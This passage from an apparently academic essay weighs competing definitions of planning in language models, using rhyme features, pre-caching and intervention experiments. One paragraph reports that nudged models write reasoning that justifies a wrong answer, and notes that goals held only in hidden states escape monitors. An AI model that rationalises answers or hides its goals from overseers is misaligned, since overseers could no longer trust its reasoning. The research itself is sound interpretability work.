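| "rabbit" at Claude's line break | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |

A model can pass a test for influence on later outputs and still fail a test for goals. The sine task is the clearest example, because its inputs are random and the stored value has no effect on them. The hypothetical "Austin" case matters more in practice, because models constantly retrieve facts a few words before they need them.

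The "accountant" case shows that planning does not require pre-caching. The feature shapes an earlier word to suit a later one, so Hanna and Ameisen count it as planning. But it is immediately useful for choosing "an", so training would favor it even in a myopic model. Planning at this range therefore needs no off-diagonal gradient and is compatible with a myopia gap of zero. Only plans stored for later words combine pre-caching with a goal. The "rabbit" features seem to be stored this way at the line break, because the line in the printed example begins "His hunger was" with or without them.

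The "accountant" case would fail Nainani and colleagues' criteria because no token between "an" and the noun could change. Other cases may meet their criteria but fail Hanna and Ameisen's. If suppressing a feature changes the intervening words at random, the precursor influence criterion can still be met, whereas Hanna and Ameisen also require the new words to lead to a specific later word or concept. Neither definition is stricter in every case, so a claim that a model "plans" or "improvises" can depend on which one the researchers used.

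### Rereading a constraint

Most of the models that Ma and Rui tested keep using the rhyme word from the first line instead of a copy at the line break. Whether this is planning depends on when the models use the word and what it changes.

In Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen traced a mechanism that retrieves the rhyme sound only near the end of the line. Features that detect the approaching end of a line direct attention to the end of the first line, which brings in the rhyme sound. When Hanna and Ameisen reversed these features in lines that had all rhymed, fewer than 20 per cent still rhymed in all but the smallest model. Strengthening the features at the start of the line made most models rhyme more than two tokens early. A model that works only in this way is improvising, even though the first line strongly influences the last word, because it writes most of the line before it chooses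 a word that fits.

A model that rereads the rhyme word at every step is a harder case, because the words in between may then help set up the ending. It seems arbitrary to deny that this is planning just because the model uses a written reminder, since people following a shopping list are also carrying out a plan. However, the model would not yet have selected a final word. Dozens of words rhyme with "light", and planning to end on "night" requires having already selected one of them.

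A researcher could separate these possibilities by blocking attention to the rhyme word from the middle of the second line and restoring it for the last word. If the middle of the line then stopped leading up to the rhyme, the model must have been using the constraint throughout the line. If nothing changed, the model either attends to the rhyme word only at the end or holds a copy elsewhere, and patching the line break would help show which.

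The same ambiguity affects longer texts. Maar and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model nudged towards a wrong answer often writes reasoning that justifies it, and they regard this as planning the answer in advance. The nudge can influence a whole chain of thought, and the reasoning does lead up to the answer. But if the nudge states the answer in the prompt, the model can reread it at every step, so Nainani and colleagues would leave the case undecided. The distinction matters for oversight because a monitor can read a goal in the prompt but not one that exists only in hidden states.

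### How strict to be

The loosest definitions count prediction as planning. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measures how much of the variation in later tokens a model's internal vectors can account for, and interprets any positive share as planning. In a task where two models generated random samples, this share fell sharply for more distant tokens. It rose as the context grew, to nearly 0.8 for a Llama model and close to 1 for a Qwen model. A text that becomes more predictable as it goes on would produce the same rise without any planning.

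Still, there is a good case for a loose definition. In everyday speech, having the next word ready before saying it is a kind of planning, even if it doesn't affect the earlier words. A loose definition also covers choices that don't affect the words in between. Suppose a model settled on a fox at the start of a story, then wrote three sentences that would suit any animal before mentioning the fox. By Hanna and Ameisen's second condition it didn't plan, which seems wrong if editing the "fox" state would have changed which animal appeared. And for someone who monitors a model, a state that predicts a harmful action is valuable however the model uses it. Loose tests are also easy enough to run on every model, and a missed warning may do more harm than a false one.

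The argument for a strict test is that looser ones count too much as planning. Some models met Ma and Rui's weaker standard, that later content be easier to decode at one position than at others, even though their rhymes didn't depend on that position. If influence alone were enough, every remembered fact would count as a plan. Requiring the intervening words to serve the later one excludes both cases. It also matches the worry that hidden plans change what a model does before the goal becomes visible. But the strict test is hard to carry out well. In the story experiment, Hanna and Ameisen had to judge by hand whether a context suited its word, because the automated judge was unreliable on that question.

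"Planning" is better used in its stricter sense, because readers will assume that sense anyway. The fox in the imagined story is best described as a stored choice. It would be a real and possibly important influence on the text, and we could establish that influence with an edit, without claiming anything about the sentences in between.
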